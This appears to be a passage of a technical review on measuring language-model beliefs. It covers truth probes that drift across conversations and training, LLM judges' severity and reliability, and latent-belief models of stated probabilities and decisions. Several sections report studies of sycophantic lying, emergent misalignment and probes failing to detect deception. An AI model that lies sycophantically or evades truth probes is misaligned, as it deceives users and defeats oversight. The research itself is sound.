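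Both kinds of change occur in practice. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that chat formatting shifts a truth probe's offset, so they compared scores with one another instead of interpreting each one alone. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that putting relevant rather than random text before a statement mainly rotated the truth direction in larger models and mainly lengthened it in smaller ones. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth probes often respond to sentences that should not affect whether a statement is true.

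Making a prompt longer may be enough to lower a probe's score. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) fitted a probe for classification labels under one prompt, where it scored between 0.77 and 0.83. After the researchers adapted the prompt, the same probe scored between 0.16 and 0.73, and padding of the same length caused a similar drop.

### Statements that flip during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth probe's scores through conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They added a yes-or-no question to the conversation, supplied each answer in turn, and read the activations at "Yes" or "No". Their margin is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other answer, summed over many questions. Both answers follow the same conversation, so any offset common to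 both scores cancels out. A negative margin therefore means that the probe now scores the other answers higher than the factual ones overall.

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted the probe without any conversation. They then tested it in a conversation where a user announced that it was "opposite day", followed by two questions with reversed answers. The probe's margin on other science questions became negative. It may have learned which answer was expected, which is normally the true one. They therefore fitted a stricter probe that also had to separate factual from non-factual answers on opposite day, and used it for the main experiments.

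The stricter probe flipped too. The researchers replayed a published conversation about machine consciousness, and another about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. Margins for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. Margins for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

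| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness | Correct after chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

For consciousness, "correct" includes denying that the model has experiences, which is open to dispute. The chakra questions have clearer answers.

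The flip persisted after several changes to the method. It appeared in nearly every layer where the probe worked at all. Conversations that Gemma took part in had much the same effect as replayed ones. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labelled examples, was less reliable still and often did worse than chance even on general questions. The flip was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

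Openly fictional stories had much less effect. One about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin, and one about a conscious model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies, and this moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, though not above zero. It also lowered the margin for general questions, but the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a probe's separation can shrink with hardly any change in the answers.

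Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model with a second direction, fitted at the token just before the answer. With no conversation, steering made "Yes" more likely, as intended. The same steering made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. The experiment does not directly test the truth probe, which was fitted at a different token, but it shows that a direction's effect can reverse in one context and persist in another.

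### A new belief or a new meaning?

One interpretation is that the probe still reads what the model treats as true, and the model now treats different statements as true, at least in the role it is playing. The other is that the direction no longer represents truth for these statements and now reflects something else, such as which answer fits the conversation.

The stable margins for general questions show that the direction has not reversed altogether, but they are compatible with both interpretations. A character who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum, so on such questions the answer that fits the character is also the true one. The opposite-day examples rule out a probe that follows a general instruction to reverse answers, but not one that follows a particular character's views.

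Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a lasting change of belief as the explanation. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing, which would be odd for a settled belief.

But role-play sometimes changes a truth probe's scores only slightly. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures and tested false claims that those figures would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1, the training raised these claims' scores by only 0.05, even though the model stayed in character in 98.4% of its answers about its identity. The study differs from Lampinen and colleagues' in the model, the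 roles and the text at which the probe was read, so it is hard to say which difference explains the smaller effect.

Three further tests could help separate the interpretations:

- Researchers could fit a new probe within the conversation, using only general statements, and apply it to the disputed ones. If this restores the original order, the old direction had probably stopped working in that context.
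- They could ask questions whose answers depend on the disputed claim without mentioning it, both during the role-play and after it ends. A new belief should affect those answers, and a role should lose its influence when it is over.
- They could steer along the probe's direction before and after the conversation. If the direction still means "true", the same push should make the model treat a claim as true both times.

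Sturgeon and colleagues ran a version of the second test. After the role-play training, the model reasoned from the false claims in 34.5% of cases. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the emergently misaligned model, the probe's score for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model reasoned from false claims in 82% of cases. When probe scores and downstream reasoning change together like this, the more plausible explanation is that what the model treats as true has changed.

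A probe's agreement with the model's answer is, by itself, weaker evidence that the probe has kept its meaning. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and found that its output tracked the answer the model kept after the user's next message. A probe that only detected which answer the model was about to give would produce the same result.

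### From one set of weights to another

For plain facts, truth probes survive ordinary post-training well. Du and colleagues fitted probes to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text, and applied them to the instruct version, which had also been through post-training. They tested each probe on a topic that they had left out when fitting it:

| Topic | Base probe, base model | Instruct probe, instruct model | Base probe, instruct model |
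|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

In the instruct model, the base probe was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the instruct model's own probe, and it was more accurate on three topics. But on cities, the base probe was about 15 percentage points more accurate in the instruct model than in the base model, which would be hard to interpret in a study of belief change. Post-training may have improved the model's knowledge of geography, or it may have separated true from false statements more clearly at that layer.

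*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied a larger change, distillation, in which a base model trains on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probes detected harmful requests rather than truth. In four model families, distillation rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30° to 35°, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17° to 34°. Even so, the AUROC of the base model's probe, applied unchanged, moved by no more than 0.027 on the main test. A probe responds only to movement along w, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect its output.

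### Why a stable AUROC is not enough

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones score 0.4 and 0.3, the AUROC is 1. Subtracting 0.3 from every score leaves the AUROC at 1, but a before-and-after comparison would make all four beliefs look weaker. Halving every score doesn't change the AUROC either, so a change of slope can also go undetected.

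In Tsatsos's results for a second set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. After distillation, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of them. Yet the AUROC for separating these requests from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042. Distillation most likely raised the scores of both groups. An auditor would have missed this by looking only at the AUROC, and might have concluded from the scores alone that the distilled models represented the same requests as more harmful.

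Accuracy is slightly better than AUROC for detecting shifts in a probe's scores because it depends on a threshold, but it changes only when a shift moves a statement across that threshold. Calibration is more sensitive. Bao and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes improved a probe's AUROC but worsened its calibration.

### Where truth probes transfer badly

A probe can also stop ranking true statements above false ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fitted probes in Llama 3.3 70B to five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims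 expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks for false statements, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe fitted to this second kind had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false ones above true ones.

A single probe fitted to all the kinds of statement together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions ranging from ones that work for every kind of statement to ones that work for only one. A probe fitted to plain facts may combine several of these directions, in which case its scores will change meaning when the kind of statement changes.

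Post-training seems to make truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic lying. Probes fitted to other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. So Du and colleagues' finding that the truth direction survives post-training holds for simple factual statements but not for every use of a truth probe.

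This matters for studies in which a user argues with the model, because researchers may want to know whether a model that concedes has changed its belief or only its answer. A probe fitted to plain facts is barely informative in these cases. The label "lying" also assumes that the model still believes its original answer. If the user's claim to expertise persuaded the model, it would be correct for the probe to detect no lie.

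Harder tasks and new instructions also cause problems for probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe in Llama 3.1 8B to statements about whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was only 0.57 when the list had five cities, although a probe fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the best truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original. In some early layers, a probe fitted to statements such as "Paris is in France" ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time.

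### Frozen or refitted?

If a probe may drift when the context or weights change, researchers can refit it after the change. They fit a new w and b to labelled reference statements in the new state, whereas a frozen probe keeps its original values. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted their probes after each kind of training and used the reference statements to reset their 0-to-1 scale.

Suppose a claim scores 0.50 on this scale before an event. Afterwards, a shift in the activations may lower every frozen score by 0.10, or the beliefs themselves may change. In the table, beliefs are on the same scale and the slope stays the same.

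| What happened | Claim, frozen probe | Claim, refitted probe | True change in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations shifted, and no belief changed | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |
| Every belief fell by 0.10, including those in the references | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.50 | −0.10 |
| The activations shifted, and belief in the claim rose by 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Belief in the references fell by 0.10, and the claim held | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0 |

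The frozen probe shows a false update in the first row and misses a real one in the third. The refitted probe misses a real update in the second row and shows a false one in the fourth. The first two rows have the same readings for both the references and the claim, as do the last two, so the probe scores alone can't show which probe to trust. That depends on whether the event could have changed the model's belief in the references. A conversation about chakras probably doesn't change a model's beliefs about chemical symbols, but training that makes the model more sceptical in general may.

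Refitting the probe is even riskier if the references include the claim under study. The researchers label that claim false, so fitting favors a direction that classifies it as false, whatever the model now believes. The references should therefore exclude the claim and anything closely related to it.

Refitting a probe may not restore its original performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe while a model learned to code by reinforcement learning. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. The gap between the final scores suggests that the frozen probe had become less suited to the model, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from lost information.

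A third option is to realign the activations. In the training runs in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The researchers then fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) between the activations for the same inputs at different stages. Fitting the map needed no true-or-false labels and restored the probes in all nine cases, while rotation alone recovered about half of the drift. In a study of belief, the inputs used to fit the map raise the same problem as the references, because the map can also remove a change in belief that those inputs share.

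Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one is a useful check. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.58 between the truth probes of the original and misaligned Llama models. This suggests a large rotation, although Tsatsos points out that separately fitted probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree. The rise in belief was at least as large with the original model's probe as with the refitted ones, so refitting did not create the effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise found the same results whether it used a shared readout for the trained models or one fitted to each. In the table's terms, such agreement means that the references have not moved on the frozen scale. A common shift could then go undetected only if a change in the model's belief in the references cancelled it out.

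## What does a judge model measure when it reads belief from free text?

A judge has no access to the activations that a probe reads. It scores a finished text, so two steps separate its score from the latent belief: the first model puts the belief into words, and the judge turns those words into a score. Each step has its own offset and slope. If stance is how strongly the text supports a claim, from 0 to 1, then

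stance = a + b × θ

score = c + d × stance

Putting the first line into the second gives

score = (c + d × a) + (b × d) × θ

The slopes of the two steps, from belief to text and from text to score, multiply. If the stance in the text changes by 70% of a change in belief, and the score changes by 90% of a change in stance, then the score changes by 63% of the change in belief. Word choice, hedging and refusals affect the first step, and the judge's severity, rubric and scale affect the second.

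The stance of a text need not correspond to any degree of belief. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues asked models questions such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that simply answers the question will list mechanisms, and a judge will probably score the answer as hostile to immigration. The same model might well call the premise doubtful if asked about it directly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their scores for such questions may partly reflect engagement with the premise.

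### Forced choice and open text

Early evidence that format matters came from the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, put the propositions to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B in two formats, with ten wordings of each. The model had to either pick an option from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in forced choice and mostly disagreed in open text, and neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition.

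GPT-4 judged the open answers, and its labels matched human labels in 99% of a sample from Mistral and 100% of a sample from GPT-3.5. Errors by the judge therefore can't explain the reversals, so they must have arisen when the models produced their answers. All the reversals went in one direction, so a general tendency to disagree in open text, or to agree in forced choice, would account for many of them.

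Those models are long out of date, but newer models' answers still differ between the two formats. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on contentious political topics. The models either chose a point on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which three judges scored on the same scale. In the seven open-weight models, matched scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases.

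The format also changed how far the same kind of influence moved the scores. For Mistral Large, replacing one side's loaded terms with the other's (such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants") moved the score by 1.01 points in multiple choice and 0.80 in open text. Building one side's assumptions into the question, instead of the other's, moved it by 0.59 points in multiple choice and 2.21 in open text. This second treatment used different tasks in each format, which explains part of the contrast. Even so, a formula for converting scores between formats could be badly wrong for one kind of influence if it was estimated from another.

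Some open-text answers also get no usable score. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 answers to political statements from 11 models, using 30 prompt variants, and found that the measured political bias was often unstable across prompts. They kept only answers that their classifier labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, which removed about a third of the data. Such a filter improves accuracy but can hide a change of belief. Suppose 80 of 100 answers clearly support a claim before the model reads an argument, 40 do so afterwards, and the rest are too hedged to classify. If researchers drop the hedged answers, the rate of support is 100% both times. Faulborn and colleagues' "neutral" label should catch some hedged answers, but probably not all.

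### Severity, rubrics and versions

A judge's severity is its tendency to give low scores to texts of a given quality. The largest measurements come from school essays. In a preregistered audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6), but the judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Researchers who choose a judge by its correlation with human scores therefore don't learn how severe it is.

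Trained human raters differ much less than judge models do. On four sets of English essays, the judge models' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human raters differed by at most 1%.

New versions of a judge can change its severity too:

| Old and new judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
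| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Researchers can't always avoid switching judges. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4, the judge that Slocum and colleagues used, partway through the study because the provider restricted it as a legacy model.

The rubric also affects how severely a judge scores. When the judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. Rewording the rubric barely changed the judges' order of severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

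Severity can also vary with the text. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Regression to the mean inflates these figures, because Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the same noisy human scores used as the reference. A check on four sets of English essays avoided this problem by using a second human rater. The judges compressed the scale on two sets, did not compress it on the third, and stretched it on the fourth. A researcher would therefore have to estimate a judge's slope on the texts under study.

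These offsets may differ in size when judges score expressed belief instead of essay quality. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared their three judges' ratings of political stance. Each pair of judges chose the same category (for, neutral or against) for 70% to 78% of answers from open-weight models, but for only 40% to 58% of answers from the three closed models. Human raters checked 200 answers and agreed with the judges' median score on the side taken in 80.5% of them. However, all 200 came from open-weight models, on which the judges had agreed more often.

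The choice of judge had little effect on average shifts. Estimates from a single judge differed from those based on the median by 0.09 points on average, probably because each judge scored both sides of the comparison, so its severity largely cancelled out. The choice mattered more for individual reversals, where the share of open answers that switched sides when the loaded terms changed ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across judges.

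### Item-response models of judges

Item response theory can separate a judge's severity from the texts it happens to score. Let q be the latent property under judgment, such as the quality of a text. Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, as did Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, whose version is

log [P(score = k + 1) / P(score = k)] = q − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold k

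Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a text a 3 or a 4. If the judge were one unit more severe, the probability of a 4, given that the score is either 3 or 4, would fall from 0.50 to 0.27.

This model assumes that all judges respond equally steeply to differences in q. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded response model, which drops that assumption:

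P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(q − β_k)))

The discrimination α corresponds to a slope, and the thresholds β_k set how much quality each score requires. Choi and colleagues gave each judge four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version has its own α and β_k, but a text's quality q is the same across all four.

Choi and colleagues then compute two numbers for each judge and criterion. The first, prompt consistency, is how much the variation in q among texts with the same score differs between prompt versions. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in the estimates of q that does not come from estimation error. They accept a relative difference of up to 0.10 for the first and a reliability of at least 0.70 for the second. None of their seven judges met both limits on every criterion. The rating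 scale made a large difference in some cases. For example, GPT-4o's reliability in rating how natural a dialogue sounds was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

Like AUROC, both numbers could stay the same if a new prompt raised every score by one point without hitting the top of the scale. To detect such a uniform shift, researchers have to compare the thresholds themselves, or simply the average scores for the same texts.

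Reliability also depends on which texts the judge scores. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues treating a reliability below 0.70 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. In a study of belief change, an event that makes a model's answers more alike would lower the coefficient even if the judge had not changed.

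A judge model validated by reasonably good overall agreement with people may still struggle with texts that they find easy. Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to people's and language models' ratings of news summaries, then looked at which ratings deviated most from the Rasch model's predictions. Between human experts and the larger language models, estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of the deviations correlated at only 0.09.

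### Stability and sensitivity

A judge that gives every text the same score is perfectly stable but useless, so *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties. Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. Seven judges graded whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and three people checked which edits made a claim stronger or broader. The researchers set each judge's cut-off to keep its invariance at 0.90 or more. On average, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319.

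| Edit to the claim | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5% |
| Conditions removed | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Irrelevant edit | 5.5% |

The judges detected a broader claim more often than a more confident one. This is a problem for research on belief, because a model that becomes more certain may only change "may improve" to "improves". If a judge misses such changes, its scores would vary too little with the model's belief.

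These figures probably understate what a judge can do in a belief study. Chen and colleagues counted only changes that crossed the cut-off, and an average of raw grades might pick up smaller ones. Their rubric also covered evidence rather than confidence, and the judges were mostly small, cheap models. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561.

### From "unlikely" to a number

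If the rubric asks for a probability, the judge has to convert words into numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to place 11 expressions on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They placed most other expressions higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people.

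When the prompt also asked for an explanation, each model's answers usually varied less, but the models differed more from one another. A rubric that requires judges to explain their scores may therefore make each judge's scores more consistent but increase the differences between judges.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and later turn the phrase back into a number. The most advanced models usually recovered roughly the original number, while a few models did no better than chance. When one model writes and another judges, the judge also has to give each phrase the same number the writer does. If the writer uses "possible" for a belief of 0.37 and the judge reads it as 0.51, the score is 0.14 too high before the judge applies any rubric.

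A judge's own beliefs can also affect how it reads a text. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher number to the same expression of uncertainty when they believe the statement it accompanies. A judge that believes cakes bake at 350°F may therefore read "probably 450°F" as less confident than the writer intended.

### A number before and an essay after

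Suppose a study asks a model for a probability before a debate and has a judge score an essay the model writes afterwards. The debate raises the model's belief, θ, from 0.70 to 0.80. Assume that the self-report equals θ, that the essay's stance is 0.10 + 0.70θ because the model hedges, and that the judge's score is −0.05 + 0.90 × stance.

| | Before (θ = 0.70) | After (θ = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.70 | 0.80 |
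| Stance of the essay | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Judge's score | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The study reports a fall of 0.16, from 0.70 to 0.54, although the belief rose by 0.10. In the first state, hedging lowers the reading by 0.11 and the judge lowers it by another 0.11. The rise in belief then adds back only 0.06.

The gap is larger for stronger beliefs. A belief that stays at 0.95 appears to fall to 0.64, while one that stays at 0.10 hardly seems to change. The researchers might conclude that debate mainly weakens a model's firmest beliefs.

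A different essay prompt can reverse the error. If the prompt demands a clear stance, as Röttger and colleagues' open-text prompts did, a model with a belief of 0.60 can write an essay entirely in favour. The judge might then score it 0.85, and the belief would appear to have risen by 0.25.

Using essays both times doesn't make the scores comparable if the judge changes. If a new version of the judge were 0.13 more severe, about the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the scores in the table would fall from 0.48 to 0.41. To remove this error, researchers can keep the early essays and have one judge score both sets without being told which came first.

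## Is there one belief behind the different readings?

Converting a self-report into a probe's units, or correcting an essay's score for hedging, makes sense only if both readings depend on the same quantity. Measurement invariance between two channels also requires this shared quantity. There are three views of what the readings depend on.

On the one-belief view, a model has a single degree of belief in each claim, and each channel reads it with its own offset, slope and noise. Two channels may differ greatly in level, but with enough repeated readings they should rank the claims in the same order. On the several-states view, a model has several partly independent states, such as how readily it produces an answer and how it later assesses that answer. These states usually agree because the same training shaped them, but an event can change one without changing the other. On the response-format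 view, nothing carries over from one kind of question to another, and any regularities in the answers are specific to the format requested, such as a percentage or an essay.

If the one-belief view is right, a conversion formula estimated from a bridge sample has a good chance of still holding after the event. If there are several states, the formula will still hold only if the event changes them together. If the response-format view is right, the apparent update in a mixed-channel comparison is the difference between two unrelated numbers, and researchers can only report the change within each channel.

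### Four standards for a belief

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask for more than predictive success and look for a representation inside the model. They propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

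| Standard | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reading is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | A probe classifies "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | The reading roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and paraphrases get the same score | A claim scores 0.80 and its negation 0.70 |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for every subject | The direction for "true" reverses between geography and arithmetic |
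| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Altering the representation leaves the answers unchanged |

No single standard is enough. Accuracy on settled facts alone is too weak, because many properties, such as being both true and easy to check online, coincide with truth on any list of such facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences to the test, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also too weak, because "true in a certain fictional world" follows the same logic as "true".

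The uniformity requirement bears most directly on the dispute between the three views. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth in a "piecemeal" way, with different mechanisms for different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because a pattern that appears piecemeal when read with a simple linear probe may appear uniform when read with a better method.

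The standards apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how its beliefs at different times should be related, and they hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable when the weights change. The standards also don't require two channels to share a scale, so a self-report and a probe could both do well on all four and still differ by 0.13 on every claim.

### Sixteen answers about one case

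Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that researchers could identify stable beliefs from behaviour alone, partly because nobody can pay a language model for honest forecasts. Smolin and Wilder nevertheless tested the one-belief view through behaviour. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average outcome.

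Each case came with 16 prompts:

- One asked for a probability between 0 and 1.
- Two asked for a rating, either on a five-point scale of likelihood or as a choice among five ranges of probability.
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Four asked for a decision and gave the probability above which the model should act.
- Four asked for a decision and gave the cost of missing a true case relative to a false alarm.
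- Four offered a bet.

The last twelve prompts form matched sets. A bet that wins r points if the event is real and loses one point otherwise gains points on average when r × p > 1 − p, where p is the probability of the event, or p > 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. The same threshold applies if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

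Their statistical model connects all 16 answers to one latent belief θ per case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the link is

log-odds of yes = α_j + β_j × log-odds of θ

where β_j must be positive. The ratings have a similar link with a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring categories. The stated probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1, whose mean is θ. Given θ, the 16 answers are assumed to be independent, so θ alone has to explain why they agree. The restrictions on the links are essential, because with arbitrary links a single real number could encode any pattern of behaviour.

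The researchers estimated the links on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred θ from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The highly capable models reached 0.80 to 0.95, and θ explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the held-out answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

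Adding a second latent dimension didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so these answers show no sign of several states. This evidence is limited to the cases tested, because two states that rise and fall together across all the patients would look like one. The researchers also fitted the decision links on two kinds of prompt, such as thresholds and costs, and used them to predict answers to the third kind, such as bets. For the best models, these predictions stayed accurate even when the domain was also new. This is hard to reconcile with the response-format view, because the fit used no answers in the new format.

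For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, measured as concordance above chance (0.5). For example, if the other answers together give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the share is 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. This measures how well the stated probability orders the cases, not whether its level is right, because the statistical model uses the stated probability to define the scale of θ.

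### One belief with several thresholds

The weaker models' decisions depended on the prompt's framing. The fitted threshold of a prompt is the value of θ at which yes and no are equally likely, so its log-odds are −α_j / β_j. If a model followed its instructions exactly, matched prompts would have the same threshold. In the weaker models, the threshold was often higher for accepting a bet than for the equivalent decision in another form. This may be risk aversion, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational. The framing effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they show.

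Suppose β is 2 for two matched prompts, and the fitted threshold is 0.20 for the screening decision and 0.30 for the bet. For a patient with θ = 0.25, the model recommends screening with probability 0.64 but accepts the bet with probability 0.38. If someone asked about screening before an event and offered the bet after it, the model's confidence would appear to fall even though θ stayed at 0.25. The one-belief view can therefore be true of a model whose channels are not invariant, and it gives us a reason to expect that a conversion exists.

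All 16 outputs are text answers, and in the published prompts the model writes out its reasoning before each one. The study therefore does not cover probes or token probabilities read without reasoning, and it does not explain the mismatches between ratings and probes described earlier. Researchers could extend the test by adding a probe as a seventeenth output and checking whether the θ inferred from text predicts the probe's output.

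Most of the evidence also comes from differences between cases, whereas an update is a change within a single case. The study's closest test of such a change used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers sampled 20 chains of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each chain. Answers given after the same chain usually predicted one another better than answers given after different chains about the same case. So when reasoning shifts a model's stated probability, its decisions tend to shift too. However, the reasoning was still in the context, so every answer may simply have followed the reasoning's conclusion.

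### What a decision reveals beyond the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests a stated probability without inferring a latent one. It assumes that the agent chooses roughly by expected benefit, possibly with some randomness. The expected benefit of each action depends on the case only through the agent's belief. Among cases where the agent holds the same belief, its choice of action should therefore carry no further information about the truth.

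Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 20% probability of disease and recommends screening for 100 of them. If 30 of those 100 have the disease and 10 of the other 100 do, the stated probability is calibrated, but the recommendation separates sick from healthy patients better than the probability does. The model must have used information for the recommendation that the stated probability does not reflect.

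An agent that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass this test. The paper therefore adds a second condition: as the stated probability of disease rises, choices must shift towards actions that are more valuable if the disease is present. Neither condition requires the researcher to know what the agent values. The study used diagnostic tasks from four medical settings. It elicited probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. The decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

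Failing the first test doesn't refute the one-belief view, because a model might hold beliefs of 0.17 and 0.23, round both to 0.20 when stating them, and act on the unrounded values. Smolin and Wilder repeated the test with the inferred θ in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the overall rate of the outcome.

### A test with reversed items

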